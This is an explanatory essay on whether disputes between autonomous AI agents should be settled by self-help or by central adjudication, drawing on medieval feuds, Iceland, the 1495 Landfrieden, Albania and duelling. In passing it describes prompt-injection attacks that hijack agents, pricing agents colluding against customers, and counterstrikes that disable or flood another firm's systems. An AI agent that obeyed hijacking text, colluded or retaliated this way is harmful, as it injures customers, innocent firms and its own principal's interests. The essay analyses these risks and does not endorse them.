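# Should disputes between autonomous AI agents be settled by self-help or by central adjudication?

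## What counts as a dispute between AI agents, and the two ways to settle it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can answer for it in law. When one principal's agent harms another principal's agent, by accident or on purpose, the harmed side can respond in two ways. It can use self-help, the legal term for carrying out a remedy itself without first asking any authority. Or it can seek central adjudication, a decision by a third party with recognised authority over both sides, such as a court, an arbitrator or an online platform.

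Agents of different firms are only beginning to interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reported that in mid-2026 firms still rarely set up agents to coordinate with one another. But much of the groundwork exists. Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers, who are still represented by people. Contributors to open-source projects use coding agents to work in parallel on the same code. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to pay for purchases through Mastercard.

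### Why agents collide

Sometimes the agents' instructions are incompatible. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model on the American convention that drivers yield to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention that they yield to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Business agents can fail in the same way when, as Reid and colleagues point out, a data field labelled "deadline" means one thing to the sender's agent and another to the receiver's.

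Scarcity also causes disputes. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and cancel all but one later, which benefits only its user. Hammond and colleagues, who give that example, also describe a 2024 test called GovSim, in which groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models at the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

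Deals between agents can also fail. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 post in which an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, asked what happens when agent A pays agent B for a service and B never delivers. A deal can go wrong even without bad faith. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer realises halfway through a negotiation that it has authorised its agent to spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit, and by then the seller may have shipped the goods.

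The last cause is deliberate attack. One agent might hack another to cut off its resources and demand payment for restoring them. Attackers also plant text that hijacks any agent that reads it. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 such attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours.

These disputes can arise even when principals mean well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares an agent's instructions to an incomplete contract, because no designer can spell out every case. The agent may therefore end up pursuing something its principal never meant. The paper also describes a temptation for principals to build agents that bargain hard. A negotiator who is less desperate for a deal tends to get better terms, and a principal can set an AI's preferences far more freely than it can choose a human negotiator's temperament. If every principal does this, deals that would have benefited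 both sides may fall through.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among agents by whether the agents share the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same objectives and conflict if their objectives partly differ. They define conflict broadly as any outcome in which one party could have been made better off without making another worse off, which includes lawsuits, wars and the depletion of a shared lake. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing agents keep prices high at customers' expense.

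Fights over scarce resources, broken bargains and attacks are mostly conflicts in this sense. The two drivers are a case of miscoordination, which a shared convention would prevent without a remedy against anyone. It can still turn into a dispute, because the principals' money is separate and somebody has to pay for the crash. Colluding agents have no complaint against each other, but they injure the customer. The authors expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating, but they do not expect the same of conflict, which greater capability may make worse.

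### Who the parties are

An agent cannot go to court in its own name. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, imagines an agent that buys market data and never receives it. The agent might be able to draft a claim, but it has neither legal personhood nor standing (the right to bring a claim before an adjudicator). The parties to a legal claim are therefore the principals, though it can be hard to trace an act to the right principal.

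Amazon, for example, went to court to stop the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent from buying goods on Amazon's site for its users. A lower court issued a temporary ban. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The agent itself was never a party to the case, and the judges had to decide which human or company was responsible for its clicks.

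Legislators may change the law in either direction. Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). A Kentucky state representative is introducing a bill to confirm that an AI cannot be a person (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) proposes a company that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property, sue and be sued. Even under that proposal, the company would be the party in court.

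### The ladder of self-help

In an invented case, a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent that reads offers, compares prices and places orders. One morning it receives thousands of requests under the name of a regular supplier's sales agent. The purchasing agent works through them all while real orders wait, and the manufacturer loses $50 a minute. The supplier's agent may have a fault that makes it keep resending the same message, the supplier may be doing it on purpose, or a stranger may be using the supplier's name. In the first few minutes, the manufacturer has no good way to tell which.

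Its options for self-help form a ladder:

1. Refuse to deal. The manufacturer stops trading with the supplier.
2. Block. A filter drops every message that carries the supplier's name before it reaches the purchasing agent.
3. Slow or decoy. The manufacturer answers each request only after a delay, or steers the flood to a dummy agent that has no orders to place.
4. Disable. The manufacturer breaks into the sending machine, or overloads it, so that the flood stops.
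5. Retaliate. The manufacturer floods the supplier's own agents or corrupts its data, to make the supplier pay for what it did.

Refusing, blocking, slowing and decoying are defensive measures, which stay within the manufacturer's own systems. Disabling and retaliating are counterstrikes, which enter, damage or disable somebody else's systems. A counterstrike over a network is usually called a "hack-back".

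The difference between defence and counterstrike matters most when the manufacturer blames the wrong firm. Suppose a stranger is using the supplier's name. If the manufacturer blocks messages from that name, it loses some genuine ones and may get a delivery late. A counterstrike against the supplier would harm a firm that did nothing wrong and give it a grievance of its own.

Disabling also differs from retaliating, though the same tools can serve for both. The reason for disabling a machine disappears when the flood stops. Retaliation has no such natural end, because it is meant to harm the other side, which may think the harm excessive and retaliate in turn. Escalation is a sequence in which each response is stronger or wider than the act that prompted it. A feud is a continuing exchange of retaliation between groups under customary rules.

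Refusing to trade with an agent again is the mildest response, but it has more force if other traders can see it. Reid and colleagues list, as one possible control, a record of each agent's past conduct that future counterparties can consult. Such a record can lead other traders to refuse the agent too, but it fails if the agent can return under a new identity.

### Adjudicators and their three tasks

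A court gets its authority from the state and binds people within its jurisdiction whether or not they agreed to it. An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties choose by contract, usually before a dispute arises. A platform, such as an online marketplace, sets terms that every participant must accept. It also runs the system the agents use, so it can limit how fast an agent sends messages or suspend the agent from trading.

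Which method is available depends on where the agents meet. Where several firms share a marketplace or a standing contract, Reid and colleagues suggest that the agreement specify arbitrators, standards of evidence and periods for cancelling large deals. Without an authoritative way to resolve disputes, each principal can keep insisting that its own agent acted correctly, and the dispute stalls. On the open internet, where an agent meets counterparties it knows nothing about, no central body can set rules for everyone.

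Adjudication consists of three tasks that separate bodies can perform. First, the adjudicator, or someone working for it, has to find the facts, such as how many requests arrived, what they cost and who sent them. This includes attribution, which means establishing which agent, and which principal, caused a harm. The second task is judging whether the conduct broke a law, a contract or a platform's rules, and deciding what should follow. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) distinguishes a poor proposal, an unauthorised acceptance and a failed execution, and argues that each needs a different remedy. The third task is enforcing the decision by force, by withholding money or by exclusion. Enforcement can fall on the agent as well as the principal. Kolt lists disabling agents, deregistering them and confiscating their assets, but doubts whether the threat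 would deter an AI system whose motives may differ markedly from those of humans or corporations.

Designers of agent systems have handled these tasks in different ways. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) separates them. When a dispute arises, the system retrieves the agents' records and checks that nobody has altered them, and a judgment follows. A program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, then records the outcome and restricts the offender's permissions. *The Agent Economy* (2026) merges the tasks. One agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment with a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out the terms of a deal automatically. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and releases the payment.

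The merged design is attractive, but it works only if a program can check the disputed fact and somebody has deposited money beforehand. In the flooded manufacturer's case, no program can check whether the supplier meant harm, and the supplier never deposited money against that possibility.

### Mixed arrangements

Judging a dispute and enforcing the judgment are separate tasks, so a society can centralise the first and leave the second in private hands. Medieval Iceland did roughly this. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an elected "law speaker" who memorised and recited the law, and who alone could declare with finality what it was. No executive enforced the law, and only victims had the right to prosecute the wrongdoer and collect compensation.

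The International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states, likewise depends on others to carry out its rulings. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) cites it as a modern example of an institution that maintains agreement about who has behaved badly and leaves punishment to everyone else. A marketplace could do the same for agents by ruling on whether the supplier's agent sent the flood, publishing the answer, and letting each trader decide whether to block that agent.

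The victim can also block first and have an adjudicator review the block later. Mixing the two methods seems to be normal. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (2013) observes that many societies, if not most, combine central and private punishment.

### The case for each

The first argument for self-help is speed. At $50 a minute, the manufacturer loses $3,000 in an hour, probably before its lawyers have begun to review the contract. Reid and colleagues concede that even well-drafted dispute clauses work only at human speed. A filter costs almost nothing, needs nobody's consent, and works even against a sender who is anonymous or lives where no court will act. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) argues more generally that punishment by individuals may be more effective in peer-to-peer networks, where the agents may not agree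 on a central punisher they all trust, or where interactions are very fast. Central authorities can also be corrupt. In the model in *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society*, giving a corrupt central institution stronger sanctions makes matters worse because it keeps private punishers from sustaining cooperation.

The first argument for adjudication is that the manufacturer may be wrong. Acting alone, it hears only its own side. A third party would ask for the supplier's logs and might quickly learn that the messages came from somewhere else. A ruling also gives both sides a point at which to stop, whereas two firms retaliating against each other can each treat the latest attack as grounds for another. Adjudication also matters when the firms are unequal. If the supplier has ten times the manufacturer's computing power and security staff, a general freedom to strike back helps the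 supplier far more than the manufacturer. A court that can enforce its rulings gives the smaller firm a remedy that does not depend on its size. These benefits depend on the court's legitimacy, meaning that even those who lose accept its decisions as binding. Otherwise, the loser can return to self-help.

### What evidence there is

Which arrangement works better is partly an empirical question about which escalates less, which can be enforced, and whose decisions people accept. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that put AI agents in conflict, from the behaviour of bots on Wikipedia, stock exchanges and blockchains, and from reports by victims of automated attacks. Most of it is recent, and many of those bots are far simpler than today's agents. Researchers can also use game theory to identify when retaliation deters. Experiments with people compare private punishment with a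 common authority, though they usually last an hour or two and involve small sums. The law of self-help shows which kinds of self-help states have chosen to allow after long experience, and researchers can measure the caseloads and delays of existing courts, arbitrators and platforms.

History belongs on the list because whole societies have lived under self-help and under central adjudication, and some moved from one to the other. Feuding families and duelling gentlemen could settle disputes by force, and their courts were absent, weak or, in their view, beneath them. The parallel is limited because an AI agent has no body to injure or family honour to defend, and its owner can copy or delete it at will. But history is still useful because researchers can't run a feud for three generations in a laboratory, or observe there what happens to it once a court opens nearby.

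## The historical record: how courts replaced the feud

Societies that feuded treated retaliation as a legal remedy, with rules on who could take part, how a feud began and how it could end. According to *The Noble Feud in the Later Middle Ages*, European nobles of that period believed that each of them had a basic right to use force to pursue his claims. They used the same words for a fight with a neighbour as for a king's war.

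### How a feud worked

In a blood feud, the whole family was liable for a killing by one of its members. If a man killed a neighbour, the neighbour's relatives could kill the man's brother or cousin in return. Every family therefore had a strong reason to restrain its own members, and a killer could not end the matter by running away. But it also meant that people were killed for things they had not done.

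Custom also required openness. A German noble who wanted to feud lawfully had to send his opponent a written challenge, and the Golden Bull, an imperial law of 1356, made him wait three days before attacking. In Iceland a killer had to announce what he had done at a nearby farm soon afterwards. If he hid it, the law treated him as a murderer, which was worse than being a killer. The announcement established at once who was responsible, so the two families could argue about compensation instead.

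A fixed scale often set the price. Wergild, or "man-payment", was the sum that the killer's side owed the victim's side, and it rose with the victim's rank. In the English kingdom of Wessex it was 200 shillings for an ordinary free man and 1,200 for a noble. Families paid partly for fear of royal officials and partly for fear of the feud that would follow if they refused.

Retaliation was harder to keep proportionate when both sides answered violence with violence. Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, a study of the Icelandic sagas and laws, describes the paradox that nobody could get even without outdoing the other side. Mediators, who often had ties to both families, tried to find a balance that each could accept without losing face.

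### Iceland: judges but no police

Between about 930 and 1262, Iceland had a national assembly and a full set of courts, but left enforcement to the victims. It also had a written body of law in the later part of that period. A few dozen chieftains shared the leadership. Farmers chose which chieftain to follow and could leave him for another.

Suppose a man killed a farmer's brother and refused to pay compensation. The farmer summoned him to the assembly, and both arrived with as many supporters as they could gather. A panel of neighbours reported on the facts, and judges appointed by the chieftains decided the case. For a serious offence the penalty was outlawry, which removed the law's protection. A lesser outlaw had to spend three years abroad. A full outlaw lost his property, anyone could kill him without owing compensation, and anyone who fed or sheltered him committed an offence. About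 two weeks after the assembly, the farmer went to the outlaw's home and held a court there to seize the property, and if he wanted the outlaw dead, it was also up to him to find the man.

The economist David Friedman analysed this arrangement in *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979). Icelandic law made claims transferable, so a victim too poor to enforce a judgment could sell or give his claim to someone with more supporters, who prosecuted the case and kept some or all of the compensation. Even a victim who gave up all the money gained some protection, since the offender still had to pay.

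Another objection is that a powerful offender could ignore the court. Friedman replied that defiance became steadily harder to sustain. The offender's defenders were legally in the wrong, every injury they inflicted led to another lawsuit, and every refusal to pay drew more people into the coalition against him. Friedman acknowledged that this works only while no offender is strong enough to defeat the coalition.

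By the thirteenth century a few families held most of Iceland's chieftaincies, so many farmers had no rival chieftain to turn to. Friedman attributed the system's collapse to two immediate causes, this concentration of wealth and power and the imported idea of kingship. Chieftains began fighting over who would rule Iceland rather than over who owed what to whom. The country became part of the Norwegian kingdom in 1262–1264 and then received two new law-books, as Sigurðsson recounts in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*.

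Friedman thought that even the last violent decades were less bloody than their reputation. He estimated that the yearly death rate from the fighting roughly equalled the American murder rate of his day. But he based his count on sagas about chieftains' wars, which may have left out lower-status victims. Modern anarchists cite Iceland as an example of order without a state, a view that Gogłoza criticises in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*. Still, the system lasted more than three centuries, so courts can evidently function for a long time without police of their own if power stays dispersed.

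### The Empire bans the feud

The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of principalities, cities and lordships centred on Germany, took the opposite course. At Worms on 7 August 1495, King Maximilian issued the Perpetual Public Peace, which banned violent feuds completely and required disputes to go to court. According to Baumbach's *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495*, rulers had announced similar restrictions several times since 1467, but this was the first permanent one. The king and the princes also founded the Imperial Chamber Court in Frankfurt, so that nobles who lost the right to feud had somewhere to sue.

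Late medieval Germany had no state with a monopoly of force and no merchant law that could compel people to keep their bargains. Volckart (2004), in *The economics of feuding in late medieval Germany*, argues that the threat of a feud made promises believable in the absence of such institutions. Banning feuds without a working court would have removed that threat without replacing it.

Feuding was also brutal, and much of the harm fell on people with no part in the quarrel. Lords burned and looted the villages of their opponents' peasants. In *Putting the Violence Back in the Late Medieval German Feud*, Sharp (2024) argues that German scholarship since the Second World War has sanitised the feud.

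The ban took hold slowly. Feuds against princes peaked in the early sixteenth century, after they had become illegal. Carroll (2023), in *Rethinking the Feud*, finds that feuding was still widespread at the end of that century and customary in many German-speaking lands well into the next. Zmora (1998), in *State and nobility in early modern Germany*, ends his account of the knightly feud in 1567. The two accounts may be compatible, because knights may have given up the formal challenge while other people kept taking revenge.

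The new court had no soldiers and little money. The Common Penny, the tax meant to fund the reforms, failed, and the new institutions needed a generation or more to become secure, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Reform (1495)*. The main sanction was the imperial ban, a form of outlawry much like Iceland's, but the Empire had princes with armies who could enforce it. In 1523 the Swabian League, an alliance of princes, nobles and cities, destroyed 23 castles of the feuding knight Thomas von Absberg and his allies. Under an ordinance of 1555, the Imperial Circles, the Empire's regional associations of territories, became responsible for enforcing the peace. In 1567 the Elector of Saxony captured the town of Gotha and executed Wilhelm von Grumbach, an outlawed knight whose men had killed the bishop of Würzburg.

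However, Zmora argues that strong princes also contributed to feuding, which grew out of their efforts to build states combined with growing inequality among the nobles. *State and Nobility in Early Modern Germany* points out that Lazarus von Schwendi, an imperial commander who described the feud's disappearance only a few years after the last one, did not credit it to the deliberate actions of public authorities.

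### Did people kill each other less?

If courts gave people a better way to settle disputes, fewer disputes should have ended in death. Historians can try to count killings over several centuries, but not most other kinds of violence. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, Eisner (2003) assembled about 390 local estimates of European homicide rates from more than ninety publications and added national statistics for later periods. The early figures come from coroners' inquests, court records and lists of killers whom towns had banished. In 1278, for example, royal judges in London recorded 145 homicides from a period of about 25 years. If the city had 40,000 inhabitants, that is roughly 15 killings a year per 100,000 people.

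| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year | Local estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 | 76 |
| 15th century | 41 | 25 |
| 16th century | 19 | 76 |
| 17th century | 11 | 107 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 65 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | mostly national statistics |
| 20th century | 1.4 | national statistics |

Homicide rates fell at different times in different places. England's average was already down to 7 per 100,000 people a year in the sixteenth century, when Italy's was 47. Scandinavia's was still 24 in the first half of the seventeenth century and fell to 3 by the first half of the eighteenth. Italy's was still 12 in the third quarter of the nineteenth.

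The estimates are rough, and within a single century the highest are typically about ten times the lowest. Court records miss killers who were never caught, so the true early rates may be higher than the table suggests. In early modern Amsterdam, perhaps only one homicide in ten brought a suspect before a judge. On the other hand, better medicine may account for part of the fall in homicide. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half the victims survived for more than a day, and modern doctors could save most such people. But Eisner notes that medicine probably made little difference before the late nineteenth century, by which time most of the fall had already happened.

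*Hard numbers?*, by Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues, makes a much more damaging case against the medieval figures. A famous rate of 110 for fourteenth-century Oxford is based on a town of about 6,000 people and only four years of records, because the historian who calculated it left out two years with few killings. A similar choice raised the figures for Nuremberg. When Schwerhoff and colleagues restored the years whose records listed other crimes but no killings, the city's average fell to 7.5, compared with 20 in Eisner's database. Newer population estimates cut the late sixteenth-century rate for Sussex from 10.1 to 3.0. The Swedish town of Vadstena reached a rate of 120, but it had only about 400 inhabitants, so this meant one killing every two years.

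Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet proved a continuous decline in violence since the Middle Ages. Our World in Data, which charts a later version of Eisner's series, also warns that the older data is often fragmented. But Schwerhoff and colleagues accept that violence probably fell in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in some well-documented places, including Amsterdam, Stockholm and parts of England. This shorter decline matters most for the argument about courts because it followed, or overlapped with, the period in which European judges took homicide cases out of families' hands.

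### Courts or something else?

Homicide rates are an imperfect measure of feuding. Most of the killings in the London records of 1278 began as quarrels, often over drink or women, and few were planned. Still, the killings that disappeared were disproportionately public fights between men, in which honour was often at stake. As the overall rate fell, women's share of the victims rose from about 7% before 1600 to 27% in the eighteenth century. Men seem to have changed how they handled insults and disputes with one another, and duelling is part of that change.

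The timing suggests that courts deserve some of the credit. In the late Middle Ages, many people still accepted revenge for a killing as a legitimate way to restore order, and courts often helped the families agree on compensation. In Zurich, judges might only fine a man who had killed to defend his honour. Between 1480 and 1530, the city fought over that leniency and largely gave it up. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges across continental Europe took over from families and sought to punish the killer instead of reconciling the two sides.

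But places with more policing were not reliably safer. Italian cities had one police officer for every 145 to 800 inhabitants and remained violent. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which had no strong central government, and in England, which had a small bureaucracy. In New England it dropped sharply between 1630 and 1800 without a matching improvement in courts or policing. Eisner concludes that the decline fits better with trust in institutions than with their power to coerce. Northern Europeans increasingly accepted the state as legitimate, while Romans and southern Italians remained deeply estranged from it.

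The sociologist Norbert Elias offered a broader explanation, arguing that people gradually learned to control their impulses, first at royal courts and then in the rest of society. In his account, the state's monopoly of force rewarded this self-control, as did longer chains of trade in which people depended on strangers. His theory therefore only partly conflicts with the claim about law courts. It is also hard to test, because nobody can measure the self-control of people in past centuries. Eisner admits that historians mostly fitted their explanations to the trend after they had found it.

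Trade on its own looks like a weak explanation. *Reputation as a common source of cooperation and violent conflict* reports that most feuds among German nobles broke out between people who were closely related and relied on one another socially and economically. If mutual dependence kept people from fighting, these nobles should have feuded mainly with strangers.

The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought violence fell as individuals were freed from sacred duties to their group, and he gave the vendetta as an example of such a duty. The legal counterpart is the move from group to individual liability. If a court punishes the killer and leaves his brother alone, the brother has less reason to arm himself. This explanation is plausible, but historians can't easily separate it from the effect of courts, because courts imposed individual liability.

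### Can a feud keep the peace?

The anthropologist Max Gluckman challenged the assumption that feuding societies need courts to be peaceful in *The Peace in the Feud* (Gluckman 1955). He drew on Edward Evans-Pritchard's studies of the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan. A Nuer man owed support to his father's kin, but he had to marry outside the group and might live and herd among people from another one. Gluckman argued that the customs that first divided people also brought them together again, because when a killing set two groups against each other, those with relatives, wives or cattle on both sides pressed for a settlement. A ritual mediator known as the leopard-skin chief sheltered the killer and negotiated compensation in cattle, but he could not force anyone to accept it.

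Gluckman's argument explains why a feud need not grow without limit, and it implies that feuds between groups with few ties to each other should be the hardest to stop. It is less useful for judging how much violence there was, because anthropologists rarely had reliable counts. The German nobles also fit the argument poorly, since they had many ties to their opponents and those ties gave them more to quarrel about.

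### Albania after 1991

Albania is a rough test of what happens when the state weakens. In the northern mountains, where governments had little reach, people had long lived by the Kanun, a body of customary law that covered property and marriage as well as revenge. The communist regime banned it. After communist rule ended in 1991, blood feuds returned, even in areas outside the north, according to research reproduced in the UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024).

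Elona Prroj, a pastor, described one of these feuds to Home Office investigators. After her husband's uncle killed a man, 25 men in the family confined themselves to their homes. In 2010 the other family killed her husband. Her family forgave them, and the remaining 24 men could go outside again. Prroj said that avengers usually choose a young, promising relative instead of the original killer, because that causes the most pain.

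Some Albanians think the revived feud has fewer limits than the old one. Pashk Lleshi, a mediator who appears in The World's *The Haunting Persistence of Albanian Blood Feuds* (2013), said that the Kanun never allowed anyone to kill a woman or child, or to kill over land or an offensive word. He thinks people no longer enforce it properly. He may be making the Kanun sound milder than it was, since according to other accounts in the Home Office note, a family could kill a man for a grave insult.

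Sources disagree widely on how many people Albania's feuds have killed. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Blood feuds in Albania exploited by criminal groups* gives a figure of at least 9,500 between 1991 and 2008. Albanian police counted 45 suspected feud murders in 1998, 32 in 2001, 5 in 2005 and 2 in 2022. Their figures for 1998 to 2008 add up to 209. If both sources are right, feuds killed about 9,300 people between 1991 and 1997, more than 1,300 a year in a country of roughly three million.

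That seems very unlikely. Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, concluded that civil society groups and some media had clearly inflated the number of killings, as UN News reported in *UN rights expert sounds alarm over ‘blood feuds’ and domestic violence* (2010). Some people had a motive to exaggerate, because a feud could support a claim for asylum abroad. Sources told the Home Office that organisations had issued false letters certifying feuds. The police count may be too low, though. A prosecutor's office in the north told the Home Office that defence lawyers disguise feud killings as ordinary murders, which carry a lighter sentence. Counting deaths also leaves out much of the harm. In 2021 the government reported that 159 people, including 25 children, were confined to their homes because of feuds.

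The police figures show a steep fall as the state recovered. Most of it came before 2013, when Albania introduced a special penalty of 30 years to life for feud murder, so that law cannot be the main cause. Emigration may have helped, since many families in feuds left the country. *Blood Feud and Its Impact on the Albanian Criminality* (Kopsaj, 2016) links feuding to the weakness of the state and finds higher crime rates in the seven districts where feuds are most common, though poverty could contribute to both feuding and crime. The case supports the view that people return to feuding when they cannot rely on the state. But the police figures begin only in 1998, so they cannot show how far feuding rose just after communism fell.

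### What carries over to AI agents

Iceland's experience suggests that a marketplace can rule on disputes between agents and leave other traders to shut out the offender, as long as no trader is too powerful to exclude. Letting small firms sell their claims to larger ones with the means to pursue them could also help. The German case shows that banning retaliation achieves little until someone can enforce court rulings. Other parts of the comparison fail. Outlawry frightened people because they could die, but an owner can restore a deleted agent from a copy. An agent also has no family to restrain it. The nearest equivalent is the principal, who can control all its agents and pay for the harm they do. Copying also means that one fault can appear in thousands of agents at once, and their victims may mistake it for a coordinated attack. Finally, the old restraints needed time to work. A German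 noble had three days to prepare or negotiate after receiving a challenge, but two agents can retaliate against each other thousands of times before any person knows they are in dispute.

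## The historical record: how duelling ended

A duel was a prearranged fight between two gentlemen under rules both had accepted. It kept the feud's formal challenge, but the quarrel involved only the two men, not their relatives, and usually ended in one meeting. The custom took shape in several European countries in the sixteenth century. Rulers banned it repeatedly, yet it lasted about two and a half centuries in England and half a century longer on the Continent (Shoemaker, 2002, *The taming of the duel*). Its history shows what can happen when an authority forbids a form of self-help that respectable people still practise.

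### Seconds and codes

A typical duel began when one man called another a liar. The insulted man chose a friend, known as his second, to ask for a retraction or an explanation. If that failed, he sent a challenge, and the other man chose a second too. By the late eighteenth century, the seconds had a duty to seek a settlement before anyone fired and, if they couldn't reach one, to stop the fight after as few shots as possible.

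Negotiating through seconds made compromise easier. A man who offered a compromise himself might look like a coward, so he had a reason to hold out even if he wanted peace. His second could make the same offer at less risk to his honour. *Lethality and deterrence in affairs of honor* (Ahn, Shea and Sandford, 2023), a study of duelling in the American South, credits this argument to the game theorist Barry O'Neill.

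Seconds had not always been peacemakers. In the late seventeenth century they often joined the fight. When the Duke of Buckingham fought Lord Shrewsbury in 1668, each brought two seconds. All six men were wounded, and two died.

The written codes also became stricter. An Irish code of 1777 let a sword fight continue until one man was "well bloodied, disabled, or disarmed". Pistols replaced swords in the second half of the century, and custom then forbade rifled barrels, which make a bullet fly straighter, and discouraged sights. Taking careful aim or practising beforehand was bad form. Most writers on duelling came to prefer a procedure in which the men stood about ten paces apart and fired together when somebody dropped a handkerchief. In 72 of the 78 London pistol duels for which Shoemaker had a count, the men fired only one or two shots. When the prime minister, William Pitt, fought George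 Tierney in 1798 over a speech in the Commons, Pitt fired his second shot into the air. The seconds then declared that both men had satisfied their honour.

The rules of duelling could not always prevent a fight when a man feared for his reputation. In 1804 Lord Camelford rejected every attempt to reconcile him with a Captain Best, because he thought Best was the finest shot in England and feared that any concession to such a dangerous opponent would look like cowardice. Camelford died of the wound he received in the duel.

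### How many duellists died

In the London duels that Shoemaker sampled, more than a fifth of the men who fought with swords died. The death rate with pistols was about a third of that, although almost a third of pistol duellists were still harmed. Irish figures cited by Ahn and colleagues show a larger drop, from 39.4% with swords to 5.6% with pistols. Shoemaker credits the rules of duelling for the lower death rate, because pistols themselves were becoming more accurate.

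Morton's *Incredible things you never knew about duelling* reports about 1,000 pistol duels across England between 1785 and 1845, the same years covered by Stephen Banks's study of English duellists, *Killing with Courtesy* (2008). About one in five of the duels was fatal. That usually means one duellist in ten died, which is close to Shoemaker's figure. American senators ran a similar risk. Ahn and colleagues found 41 who had faced fire in a duel, three of whom died. The estimate for Germany is about 20%, but this could mean the share of pistol duels that were fatal or the share of duellists who died. All these figures probably overstate the danger, since newspapers were less likely to report a duel in which nobody got hurt.

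Duels may also have become more frequent as they became safer. Shoemaker's count of recorded London duels peaked at 4.5 a year between 1776 and 1800, when pistols became the main weapon, according to Corfield in *Controlling Street Violence & Learning from the Demise of Duelling*. More newspapers may account for part of the rise, but Shoemaker thinks the lower death rate helped the custom flourish despite widespread criticism. Rules that limit self-help can therefore reduce the harm from each fight while helping the practice survive.

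### Why reasonable men agreed to fight

Economists have tried to explain duelling as a sensible choice in the right circumstances. They disagree about what men gained by fighting, and so about when men should have stopped duelling.

Schwartz, Baxter and Ryan (1984), in *The Duel*, pointed out that judges of the time were reluctant to accept truth as a defence to libel. A man could therefore win damages without the court establishing that the accusation was false, so the verdict did little for his honour. If this was the main reason men duelled, duelling should have faded once courts could clear a man's name.

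*The Duel of Honor* (Allen and Reed 2006) treats the duel as a screening device. Politicians filled offices through patronage and wanted men they could trust, but they could not directly observe how much a man had invested in his social ties. Someone with valuable ties would lose a great deal by refusing a challenge, so he would accept a modest risk of death. Someone without them would refuse, and so reveal that he lacked them. The test works only if fighting skill does not decide the result, which fits the ban on aiming. On this account, duelling should end when governments stop relying on patronage.

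Kingston and Wright (2010), in *The Deadliest of Games*, treat honour as a credit rating. Southern planters held their wealth in land and slaves, which they could not sell quickly, and owed money to lenders who could demand repayment at short notice. If a planter let somebody call him a liar, his lenders might all demand repayment at once. In the paper's model, players are repeatedly paired at random, and a willingness to fight demonstrates good faith because fighting is dangerous. Kingston and Wright predict that duelling fades when lenders start to rely on accounts and credit histories instead of a borrower's character. They guess that only about half of duellists survived, which is far too pessimistic. A lower risk makes it easier to see why men accepted challenges, but it also makes acceptance weaker evidence of good faith.

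Ahn and colleagues checked these accounts against 130 duels that two newspapers reported between 1860 and 1865. Just over a third of those with a known cause arose from politics, and only about 6% from money. They also found no cases in which a duel led to a patronage appointment. The low share for money rules out the simple account in which lenders duelled with borrowers who had failed to pay. It is less damaging to Kingston and Wright, who argue that any accusation of lying could threaten a man's credit, including one made in an election.

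Their own explanation is that the threat of a duel kept public argument civil. Two rivals compete for public esteem, and each can slander the other. If a man's true standing is θ and his rival produces an amount of libel *l*, the public sees his standing as:

θ × (1 − γ × *l* / (1 + *l*))

Here γ measures how well libel works. A duel removes a fraction α of the damage, so γ becomes (1 − α) × γ. Suppose θ is 100, γ is 0.6 and *l* is 1. Libel lowers the man's standing to 70, and a duel that removes 80% of the damage restores it to 94. He will issue a challenge if that gain is worth the risk of death, and a rival who expects a challenge will hold back on libel. The risk has to be moderate. If duels were too deadly, nobody would issue a challenge and the threat would not deter libel, while a perfectly safe duel would not impress the public. Duelling should end when the public stops believing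 that a duel clears a man's name, so that α falls to zero, or when courts become an easier way to clear it.

### Bans that failed

Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626. The next year he had the Count of Bouteville beheaded for defying the ban with a duel in a Paris square. Louis XIII's son, Louis XIV, kept up the campaign and had the marshals of France hear disputes about honour, but duelling continued after both kings had died.

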